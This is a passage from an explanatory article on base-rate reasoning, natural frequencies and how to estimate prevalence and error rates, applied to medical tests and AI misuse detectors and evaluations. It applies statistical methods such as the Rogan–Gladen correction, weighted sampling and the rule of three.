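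**Natural frequencies** are counts of this kind, made by dividing one imagined population step by step. The reader doesn't have to apply the base rate to the 8 and the 95, because they come from groups of 10 and 990, which already reflect it. With counts from separate populations, such as "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of 1,000 women without it", the reader still has to apply the base rate. Johnson and Tubau report general agreement among researchers that such counts help little more than percentages do.

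Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published the first large test of natural frequencies in 1995. Across a range of problems, participants answered about 16% correctly when given probabilities and nearly half when given natural frequencies. The researchers then gave experienced physicians a problem about a test for hidden blood in the stool, which can be a sign of colon cancer. The prevalence was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false-positive rate 3%, so about one positive result in 20 means cancer. Twenty-four physicians who received these percentages gave answers between 1% and 99%, and only one came close to the right answer. Of another 24 who received counts, 16 were right.

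Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly inferred the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram when the information was given in percentages. After a training session on turning percentages into natural frequencies, 87% inferred it correctly. The improvement reflects the training as well as the format. Gigerenzer also cites a training experiment in which people showed no sign of forgetting the method three months later, and a study of 135 schoolchildren in Beijing. None of the children could solve the problems with probabilities, but most of the sixth-graders could solve them with natural frequencies.

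Natural frequencies help outside medicine too. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers gave the right answer 19.7% of the time with percentages and 38.8% of the time with natural frequencies.

Cosmides and Tooby obtained one of the highest success rates, 72%, with a reworded version of the Casscells problem. Besides changing the format, they stated that the test never misses a case, explained that healthy people sometimes test positive, and described how a lottery had picked the people tested. Part of the rise from 18% may therefore come from removing the original's ambiguities.

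The average benefit is smaller than these experiments suggest. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), and published their full meta-analysis in 2017. *How general is the natural frequency effect* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) reports its main result, that on average 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies, so about three in four still fail with the better format.

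Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who failed such problems turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. Johnson and Tubau describe another common mistake, dividing by the whole population. In the mammography problem, that gives 8 out of 1,000 instead of 8 out of 103.

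### Why do counts help?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about why natural frequencies help. One explanation is that people and animals evolved to learn about risks one case at a time, so the mind handles counts of events well and percentages, a recent invention, badly. Experiments fit this view, because people who see a long series of cases often make judgments close to those of Bayes' theorem. The rival explanation is that natural frequencies make nested sets easy to see. The reader can see that the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 with positive mammograms, and any wording that made this equally clear should work equally well.

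Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, tested the two accounts against each other. Success should depend much more on a person's capacity for deliberate reasoning if people have to work out how the sets fit together than if they use an automatic skill shaped by evolution. Johnson and Tubau's review lists this study among several that found better performance with natural frequencies in people with higher intelligence, numeracy or cognitive reflection (the tendency to question a first intuition), which favours the nested-sets account. The evolutionary account also has some support, since people seem to do better with "8 out of 1,000 women" than with "8 chances out of 1,000", even though the sets are nested in the same way.

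Simpler arithmetic also explains part of the benefit of natural frequencies. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that performance drops sharply once a problem requires more than one operation, even if each is only an addition. Stegmüller and colleagues tested a different type of question, such as what share of all women both have cancer and test positive. These questions are fairly easy to answer with percentages, often with a single multiplication, and the usual advantage of natural frequencies did not appear, as it should have if people were simply better at reasoning with counts.

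### Is ignoring the base rate always a mistake?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that the experimenters were judging people by the wrong standard. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, where A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for either disease reports B. By Bayes' theorem, the patient still has a 19 in 23 chance of having A. Cohen thought the patient should accept treatment for B anyway, because the decision should depend on the patient's own case, not on how often each disease occurs in a population.

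Counting patients shows what is wrong with this advice. Among 2,000 such patients, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test reports B for 380 of those with A and for 80 of those with B. If all 460 took the treatment for B, 380 would get the wrong treatment. Cohen's patient could reasonably ignore the 19 to 1 ratio only if he had some reason to think it doesn't hold for people like him. It is often hard to know which population's base rate applies to a given person, but an uncertain base rate is still relevant.

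In his 1996 review, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler argued that people rarely ignore base rates altogether, and that how much they use them depends on the task. He added that base rates in real life are often unreliable or ambiguous, which can justify giving them less weight. The 1973 data are consistent with his first point, since the gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. However, that gap amounts to a change in the odds by a factor of only 1.2, when the correct factor was 5.4. Johnson and Tubau also note that many people make the opposite error and give the base rate itself as their answer, which in Eddy's problem would be 1%.

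Gigerenzer objects that a base rate of 30 engineers in 100 is relevant to Jack only if someone drew his description at random from the hundred. In the Tom W. experiment, Kahneman and Tversky said nothing about random sampling. In the engineer experiment, they said the descriptions had been drawn at random, but they had made them up. When Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, most of the base-rate neglect disappeared.

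This is good evidence that people can use a base rate once they see that it applies. It does much less to excuse the physicians' answers to Eddy's problem. The woman was attending a routine screening and the 1% referred to women at such screenings, yet the physicians' estimates were about ten times too high. Similarly, when a company runs a detector over all its traffic, the base rate for that traffic applies to the alarms, because that is where they come from.

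Experiments on this fallacy differ from the treatment of real patients. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* observes that most of them resemble algebra word problems, in which participants must come up with Bayes' theorem and apply it to the numbers supplied. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* describes physicians who had ordered tests for their own patients. If they had thought disease unlikely, they tended to read an abnormal result as normal and take no further action, which may often have been the right decision.

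Expectations can be badly wrong, however. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians estimated the chance of breast cancer in a patient before any test. Their median answer was 10%, against an evidence-based figure of 0.2%. With the error rates in Eddy's problem, a correct calculation starting from 10% gives a 48% chance of cancer after a positive mammogram, while one starting from 0.2% gives 1.6%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* also found that residents, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants overestimated the probability of diagnosis both before and after testing. Doctors who take base rates into account can therefore still misread a positive result because they start from the wrong base rate.

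### How to word a positive result

Since three people in four get the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, whoever reports a positive result should do the calculation for the reader. For the example detector, the message might be "About 1 in 12 of the conversations we flag involves misuse. The other 11 are harmless." This gives the precision directly. If the message is instead "Our 99% accurate detector has flagged this conversation", readers may take 99% to be the probability of misuse.

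A reader who wants to check the figure should get the counts behind it, all from one population: 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million conversations. The message should also say that the figure assumes misuse in one conversation per thousand. Terms such as "false-positive rate" are best left out or put into words ("it flags 1 in every 100 harmless conversations"). Numbers the reader doesn't need are also best left out, since Sloman and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers lowered performance on problems stated in percentages.

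Explaining how a false alarm happens may also help. Krynski and Tenenbaum told participants that a benign cyst can cause a positive mammogram, and the share of correct answers rose from about 25% to 45%, even though the problem used percentages. McNair and Feeney could not fully reproduce the effect and found a benefit mainly among more numerate people, but a short explanation is easy to add. If novelists asking about poisons often set off the misuse detector, its message could include this explanation.

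Low precision may lead readers to dismiss the alarm. To prevent this, the message can compare the 1 in 12 with the 1 in 1,000 for a conversation picked at random, which shows that a flagged conversation is worth checking even though it is probably harmless. The same approach works for a patient: "Of every 103 women with a result like yours, 8 have cancer and 95 do not. We now need to find out which group you are in." *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* warns that physicians who overestimate what a positive screening test means, and explain it poorly, may cause needless distress and follow-up costs.

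## Estimating the base rate where the detector will run

A vendor can supply a detector's sensitivity and specificity, but the base rate depends on where the buyer runs the detector. The buyer has to decide what counts as one case and which cases to include, then estimate what share of them are positive. The two decisions need no data, but a wrong choice can change the estimate several-fold.

### What counts as one case

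In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often signs of three kinds of distress appear among ChatGPT users and in their messages.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

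A single such message makes a user positive, so the share of users is larger than the share of messages, by a factor of seven in the first row. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, each affected user would have sent about four messages with these signs. In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the ratio between them means little.

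The base rate and the detector's error rates must refer to the same unit. Suppose the example detector checked single messages for signs of psychosis. At a base rate of 0.01%, 0.9% of its alarms would be right. Putting the user figure of 0.07% into the formula would wrongly give 5.9%, because the error rates for users are different. A harmless user who sends 30 messages in a week gives the detector 30 chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of such users that week, and fewer than 0.3% of all the users it flags will show signs of psychosis. In practice the errors probably cluster in certain users' messages, so fewer harmless users would be flagged. A company that acts on users, for example by referring them to the police, still needs error rates for users.

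OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. In a footnote, it said that its system must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania have the same estimated rate. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would double the reported figure from 0.01% to 0.02%. The post gives no error rates for the system behind the estimates.

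Other units suit other decisions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden images. This rate reflects what users encountered, so an image that a million people see counts a million times. A team that has to remove forbidden images needs the rate per image instead, because it handles each image once.

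### Which cases belong in the count

A base rate describes a group, called the **reference class**, and every case belongs to many groups. Demortier gives the example of a positive COVID test in someone who has no symptoms and has stayed home alone for two weeks. The prevalence in the whole population is too high a starting point for this person and too low for someone tested because of a fever and a cough.

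Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, but one in five is fraudulent among payments the customer has already disputed. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 would have a precision of 8% on all payments and 96% on the disputed ones, if its error rates were the same for both. A bank that tested the detector only on disputed payments would greatly overestimate its precision on all payments.

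Choosing the narrowest group does not always work. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a version of a puzzle that L. Jonathan Cohen devised in 1977. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a Scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. The most specific group contains only Alfred, so it has no track record. (In this version the counts happen to settle the matter. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must be both, and that is Alfred. Real data seldom allow such a deduction.)

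The **reference-class problem** is the difficulty of choosing which group to take a base rate from. A broad group ignores relevant facts about the case, and a narrow one contains too few cases to give a reliable rate. Roth and Tolbert argue that no statistical method solves this problem for a single person, but that it becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. If two models give very different probabilities for a large number of people, those people form a reference class. Their actual outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong and how much to correct it.

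A practical way to estimate the base rate is to start with the cases the detector will examine, after any complaint, symptom or earlier filter has selected them. The operator can then split these cases by facts known before the detector runs, such as account age, wherever the groups are large enough to measure and their rates clearly differ. If two analysts disagree about the rate among new accounts, they can label a random sample of those accounts.

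### Correcting the share flagged

The easiest estimate of the base rate is the share of cases that the detector flags, and for a rare target it is far too high. The example detector flags 10,890 of a million conversations, or 1.089%, when only 0.1% involve misuse. However, if we know its error rates, we can work backwards. The share flagged is the sum that the precision formula divides by:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

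Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. The numerator is the observed alarm rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the alarm rate expected if no case were positive. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The formula is useless for a detector no better than chance, because J is then zero. For the example detector, the numerator is 0.01089 − 0.01, or 0.00089, and J is 0.89, so the formula gives the correct base rate of 0.001.

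This works only because we know the specificity exactly. Suppose the company believes it is 99% but it is really 98.95%. The detector then flags 1.139% of conversations, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.156%, which is 56% too high. The company would then calculate a precision of 12%, when the true figure is 7.9%. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the detector flags 0.989%, less than the 1% the company expects from false alarms alone, and the estimated base rate is −0.012%.

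A negative estimate means that the assumed error rates cannot have produced the observed share of alarms. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. Zero is a possible base rate, but a reader who sees only the zero won't know that an assumed error rate may be wrong.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve tests, or 5.3%, were positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, and most of it comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the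 validation study. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the one false positive among them had tested negative, and −1.0% if there had been a second false positive.

Any margin of error for the base rate must include the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. Rogan and Gladen proposed an interval that does so, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this interval is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

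### Labelling a weighted sample

The company can have people label a random sample of conversations and count the misuse, instead of correcting the detector's count. This doesn't require knowing the detector's error rates, but it is inefficient when the target is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about ten positives, and a count of ten is compatible with a base rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

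Reviewers can estimate the base rate more precisely from the same number of labels by labeling a larger share of the flagged conversations and then weighting the results. Suppose they label 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 9,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 10.9 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 110. On average, they find 83 positives among the flagged conversations, which represent 900 positives, and 0.9 among the unflagged ones, which represent the 100 that the detector missed. The estimated total is 1,000 on average, with a standard error of about 140, compared with about 310 for a simple random sample of 10,000.

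Without the unflagged conversations, the company could not estimate what its detector misses. They are also the least reliable part of the estimate, because a single positive among them adds 110 to the total.

Pinterest's system applies the same idea to a continuous score. It draws each day's sample with probabilities proportional to an image's views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring images can be selected. For three kinds of forbidden content, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. A bad score adds little bias to the estimate, because the weights correct for the unequal sampling probabilities. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widens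 the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few images carried very large weights.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports similar gains on a company's private data. With 2,500 labels, dividing the cases into groups cut the mean squared error from 1.67 to 0.69 millionths. Sampling by score within those groups cut it further, to about 0.36 millionths.

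### Language models as labellers

Pinterest uses a language model for labelling, which brings back the problem of false positives. The company therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and has people check some of the labels. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Researchers who use language models as "judges" to grade other models' answers have the same problem, and since 2025 they have debated how to correct the judges' counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates estimated from answers that people have also graded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour **prediction-powered inference**, which subtracts the judge's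 average overcount in the human-labelled sample from the share it flags in the full data. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided the labelled cases are a random part of the data.

The next table applies their formulas to a rare target, with a true base rate of 0.1%. It uses the example detector, 10,000 human labels, and the detector's verdicts on all one million conversations.

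| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from 10,000 random labels | 0.11 |
| Prediction-powered inference, same labels | 0.10 |
| Counting the positives among the same labels | 0.032 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, same labels | 0.030 |
| Weighted sample of 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged conversations | 0.014 |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the detector. They have to subtract nearly 10,000 false alarms to count 1,000 true positives, so a small percentage error in the number of false alarms causes a large percentage error in the number of true positives. A company that can label its current traffic should therefore use the detector to choose which conversations to label. The correction formulas do better when positives are common. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, corrected judges improve most on human labels alone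 when about half of the answers are correct. But none of the seven judges they tested on one popular benchmark gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

### When the base rate has changed and there are no new labels

Chen and colleagues' recommendation holds when the labels are fresh and random, but Rogan–Gladen, which Lee and colleagues recommend, has an advantage when the labels are old. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose error rates stayed the same while the share of correct answers differed between the labelled data and the new data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference became biased because a judge's average overcount depends on the mix of cases.

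Machine-learning researchers had studied this situation earlier under the name **label shift**: the proportions of the classes change, but the cases within each class look the same as before. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method for classifiers that output probabilities. It adjusts every probability to a guessed base rate, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes gives odds of 9 to 1 that a case is a target, a guessed base rate of 0.1% changes the odds to 9 to 999. In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced a method that needs only a classifier's predicted classes. It compares the predictions on new data with the error rates from old data, and with two classes it amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

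All these methods fail if the error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any such mismatch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's errors on pairs of peer-review comments that involved AI reviewers, then also applied the correction to pairs written only by people. This assumes the error rates are the same for both kinds of pairs, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

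The estimate also depends on who supplies the true labels. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model labeled 23.3% of them educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% with the study's agreed labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels alone, and 24.0% with the second's alone.

No correction can recover the base rate if the detector never responds to the target. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check on a food-ordering chatbot that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects. The language model behind the check often noted such defects in writing, but the developers had not connected its notes to the pass-or-fail verdict. The share flagged would have been zero however many defects there were.

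### Correcting a count of AI security incidents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson, who lead the project, compared the list's expert ranking with public incident reports. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. When people checked the labels, precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that take over a model) to 13% for attacks on the databases that models search.

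A raw count would therefore overstate some risks far more than others. If we know a category's precision and recall, the correction is

true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If the classifier assigns 100 incidents to the category with 13% precision, about 13 belong there. If it finds half of all such incidents, the true count is about 26. This correction multiplies the raw count by precision and divides it by recall, so it raises the count only when recall is lower than precision. Low precision by itself lowers the count, although Lambros and Wilson write that low-precision categories receive large upward corrections. The precision must come from the same collection of incidents as the raw count, because precision changes with the base rate.

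They used a Bayesian version of the correction, which replaces each error rate with a range of plausible values and carries the uncertainty into the final ranking. Many of the ranks span ten or more places. Some of the inputs were assumptions. They had no measured precision for incidents from a database of news reports. For 16 of the 20 categories, they also had no measured recall and assumed about 1%, which multiplies a count roughly a hundredfold. A single reviewer supplied the reference labels and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of 1,200 incidents.

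The corrected ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' (a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. Correcting for labelling errors cannot fix this reference-class problem, because the data describe reported incidents and the experts were judging risk. The 2026 list gives the incident data a quarter of the weight and the expert vote three-quarters. Three categories, including the one with 13% precision, are ranked by the vote alone because Lambros and Wilson could not estimate their recall.

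### When no estimate is good

Before launch, a company may have no labels and only a rough idea of how common misuse is. It can then calculate precision over a range of base rates and error rates. The next table does this for a detector with 90% sensitivity.

| Base rate | Precision if 0.5% of harmless cases raise alarms | Precision if 1% do | Precision if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
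| 0.1% | 15% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 31% | 18% |

Edwards and colleagues recommend such a range when validation data are missing, and advise dropping any combination that the observed share of alarms rules out. If the detector flags 1.1% of traffic, for example, the last column is impossible, because false alarms alone would make up about 2% of traffic. The share flagged also limits how high the base rate can be. If a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1.1% of cases, the base rate is at most about 1.2%, even if every alarm is right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning by finding the failure rate that best fits the data while keeping the judge's error rates within set limits.

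A wide range for the base rate may still be enough to make a decision. Suppose the reviewers can handle the workload if at least one alarm in 20 is right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this requires a base rate above 0.058%, or about one conversation in 1,700, so the company only needs to know whether misuse is more common than that. Once the detector is running, reviewers can check its precision directly by reading 200 randomly chosen alarms. If 17 are right, the precision is probably between 5% and 13%.

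## Measuring error rates and checking that they carry over

A buyer who has estimated the base rate still needs the detector's two error rates. The vendor measured these on a set of cases that may be too small to estimate a very low error rate, and that may differ from the cases the detector will be used on.

### How many negatives a test needs

Suppose a vendor runs a detector on n harmless conversations and it flags none of them. The measured false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate, f, may be higher. The detector leaves any one harmless conversation unflagged with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it leaves all n unflagged with probability (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

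(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**: if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule, taken from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

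To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a vendor needs to run it on 3/0.0001, or 30,000, harmless conversations without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, so the vendor needs about 47,000. The detector's true rate must be well below 1 in 10,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. At exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 conversations without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and at a tenth of that rate it would still fail about one test in four.

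These figures assume independent errors. If the 30,000 conversations come from only 300 users, a detector that classifies one of a user's conversations correctly will probably classify the others correctly too, so the test is equivalent to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

The rule also applies to safety tests of AI models, where the event is a harmful answer. One widely used test has 520 prompts, and a model that answers all of them harmlessly could still have a harm rate of almost 0.6% on prompts of that kind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence from such a result with a likelihood ratio between two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides the odds by only about 1.3, which is hardly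 any evidence. Dividing those odds by ten would take a clean result on about 4,600 prompts.

The difficulty in measuring sensitivity is finding enough positives. If a detector catches 90 of 100 known positives, its estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners that read records of AI models taking tests and look for faults in the tests, such as broken tools or leaked answers. The records collected for development contained few clear faults, so the researchers tampered with the tasks to create more. They used these artificial faults only for development, not in the final evaluation, because a scanner that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

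### What the uncertainty does to precision

A small uncertainty in the false-positive rate can make precision very uncertain. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was new and had produced no positives in the 13,000 newborns screened before Casey.

If the false-positive rate is zero, the PPV is 100%. But by the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make the PPV 1.7%. That range is too wide for a doctor to tell parents much about a positive result.

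Smith and his co-authors, one of whom was Casey's father, narrowed the range by adding outside knowledge. After talking to the test's developers, they guessed a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and weighted this guess as if it came from 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results lowered the rate to 1 in 14,000, for a PPV of 5.3%. Other reasonable starting guesses gave rates between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000, for PPVs between 0.9% and 11%. At any of these PPVs, Casey was probably healthy, and follow-up tests showed that she was.

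*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit of 3/n as a cautious substitute for a guess may backfire in later calculations. Assuming a high false-positive rate gives a low PPV, so a doctor who used the upper limit might wrongly decide that a sick baby needed no follow-up.

The next table applies the rule of three to a detector with 90% sensitivity that has raised no false alarms in testing. The highest possible precision is 100% in every row.

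| Harmless cases tested | Upper limit on false-positive rate | Lowest precision at a base rate of 0.1% | Lowest precision at a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 47% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

A test that produces only a few false alarms still leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. Three false alarms in 30,000 harmless cases give a 95% interval of about 0.002% to 0.03%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the detector's precision could be anywhere from 24% to 81%.

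A guaranteed limit on a detector's false-positive rate does not by itself ensure high precision. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested software that analyzes videos of gallbladder operations and confirms when the surgeon has exposed enough of the anatomy to cut safely. Standard calibration produced 8.3 false confirmations per 100 videos, and a rule with a certified limit on false confirmations produced 2.3. But total confirmations also fell, from 18.0 to 5.0 per 100 videos, so about 46% of them were wrong under either rule. No threshold could be certified to keep that share at 30% or less.

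### Mislabelled negatives

The rule of three assumes that every conversation labeled negative in the test is in fact negative. Suppose a vendor takes 30,000 conversations from ordinary traffic and labels them all harmless, although one in 1,000 involves misuse. About 30 of the labels are then wrong, and a detector with 90% sensitivity flags about 27 of those conversations. Even if it never flags a harmless conversation, its measured false-positive rate is about 0.09%, nine times the limit of 1 in 10,000. If careful reviewers remove all but one of the 30, the detector will probably flag the one that remains, and the test will record one false positive instead of none.

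The same thing happens in medicine when a new test is better than the standard used to judge it. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A PCR test found ten of the 27, and the traditional bacterial culture found eight, including five that the PCR test also found. When the culture is the standard, the other five correct PCR results count as false positives, so the test's PPV appears to be 50% when it was really 100%. Its sensitivity appears to be five out of eight, or 63%, when it was really ten out of 27, or 37%.

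A vendor can fix many wrong labels with little effort by having reviewers read every flagged case that was labeled harmless. However, reviewers who know about the flag may be inclined to agree with it. Kohn and colleagues treat this as a form of **incorporation bias**, in which the test result influences the decision about what is true. It makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, the people who graded the final test set could see the scanners' output. This let them confirm faults they would have struggled to find alone, but it may also have made the scanners look better than they were. A vendor can reduce the bias by mixing flagged and unflagged cases and hiding which are which.

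### Test cases that are too easy

A large test set with perfect labels can still give the wrong error rates if its cases are easier than real ones. Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1978 paper *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* asked why many promising medical tests had later proved worthless. One reason was that investigators had studied too narrow a range of patients. A test detects severe illness more easily than mild illness, and it rarely gives a false positive on a healthy volunteer. But in a clinic, many of the ill patients have mild disease, and many of the others have a different illness with similar symptoms. Doctors call the resulting change in error rates the **spectrum effect**, or spectrum bias.

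Kohn and colleagues show how one group of patients can change a test's measured specificity. In a study of a blood test for acute heart failure, the specificity was 76% among 842 patients who were short of breath for other reasons. Seventy-two of them had a long-standing heart problem that raised the level of the substance the test measures. Without those 72 patients, the specificity would have been about 82%.

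*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an invented example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. In one study, the infected patients come from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and the uninfected ones from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a study of the general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection. At this base rate, the hospital figures give a PPV of 78% and the population figures give 50%. Correcting for the base rate doesn't remove this difference, because the error rates differ between the two studies.

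A misuse detector faces the same risk if its vendor tests it on blatant requests for bomb instructions and harmless questions about recipes. The test should also include veiled requests and harmless conversations that resemble misuse, such as a novelist's or a toxicologist's. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about research on getting truthful answers from language models. It says the usual datasets contain only clear-cut questions and, unlike most real data, equal numbers of each class.

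### Checking only the alarms

**Verification bias** arises when the test result affects which cases investigators check. In an extreme example from Kohn and colleagues, all 1,366 children in a study had had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operate on a child who doesn't have pain in the lower right of the abdomen, so the study left out nearly all the children without this pain, most of whom were healthy. Among the children it included, the pain had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5% for appendicitis. It seemed useless as a sign because it was about as common in children without appendicitis as in those with it.

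Companies create the same bias when their reviewers read mostly alarms. Suppose reviewers check all 10,890 alarms from the example detector and a random 1% of the unflagged conversations. They find 900 true positives, 9,990 false positives, about one miss and about 9,890 true negatives. If they pool these counts, sensitivity appears to be 99.9% and specificity 50%. They can recover the true figures of 90% and 99% by counting each unflagged conversation in the sample 100 times.

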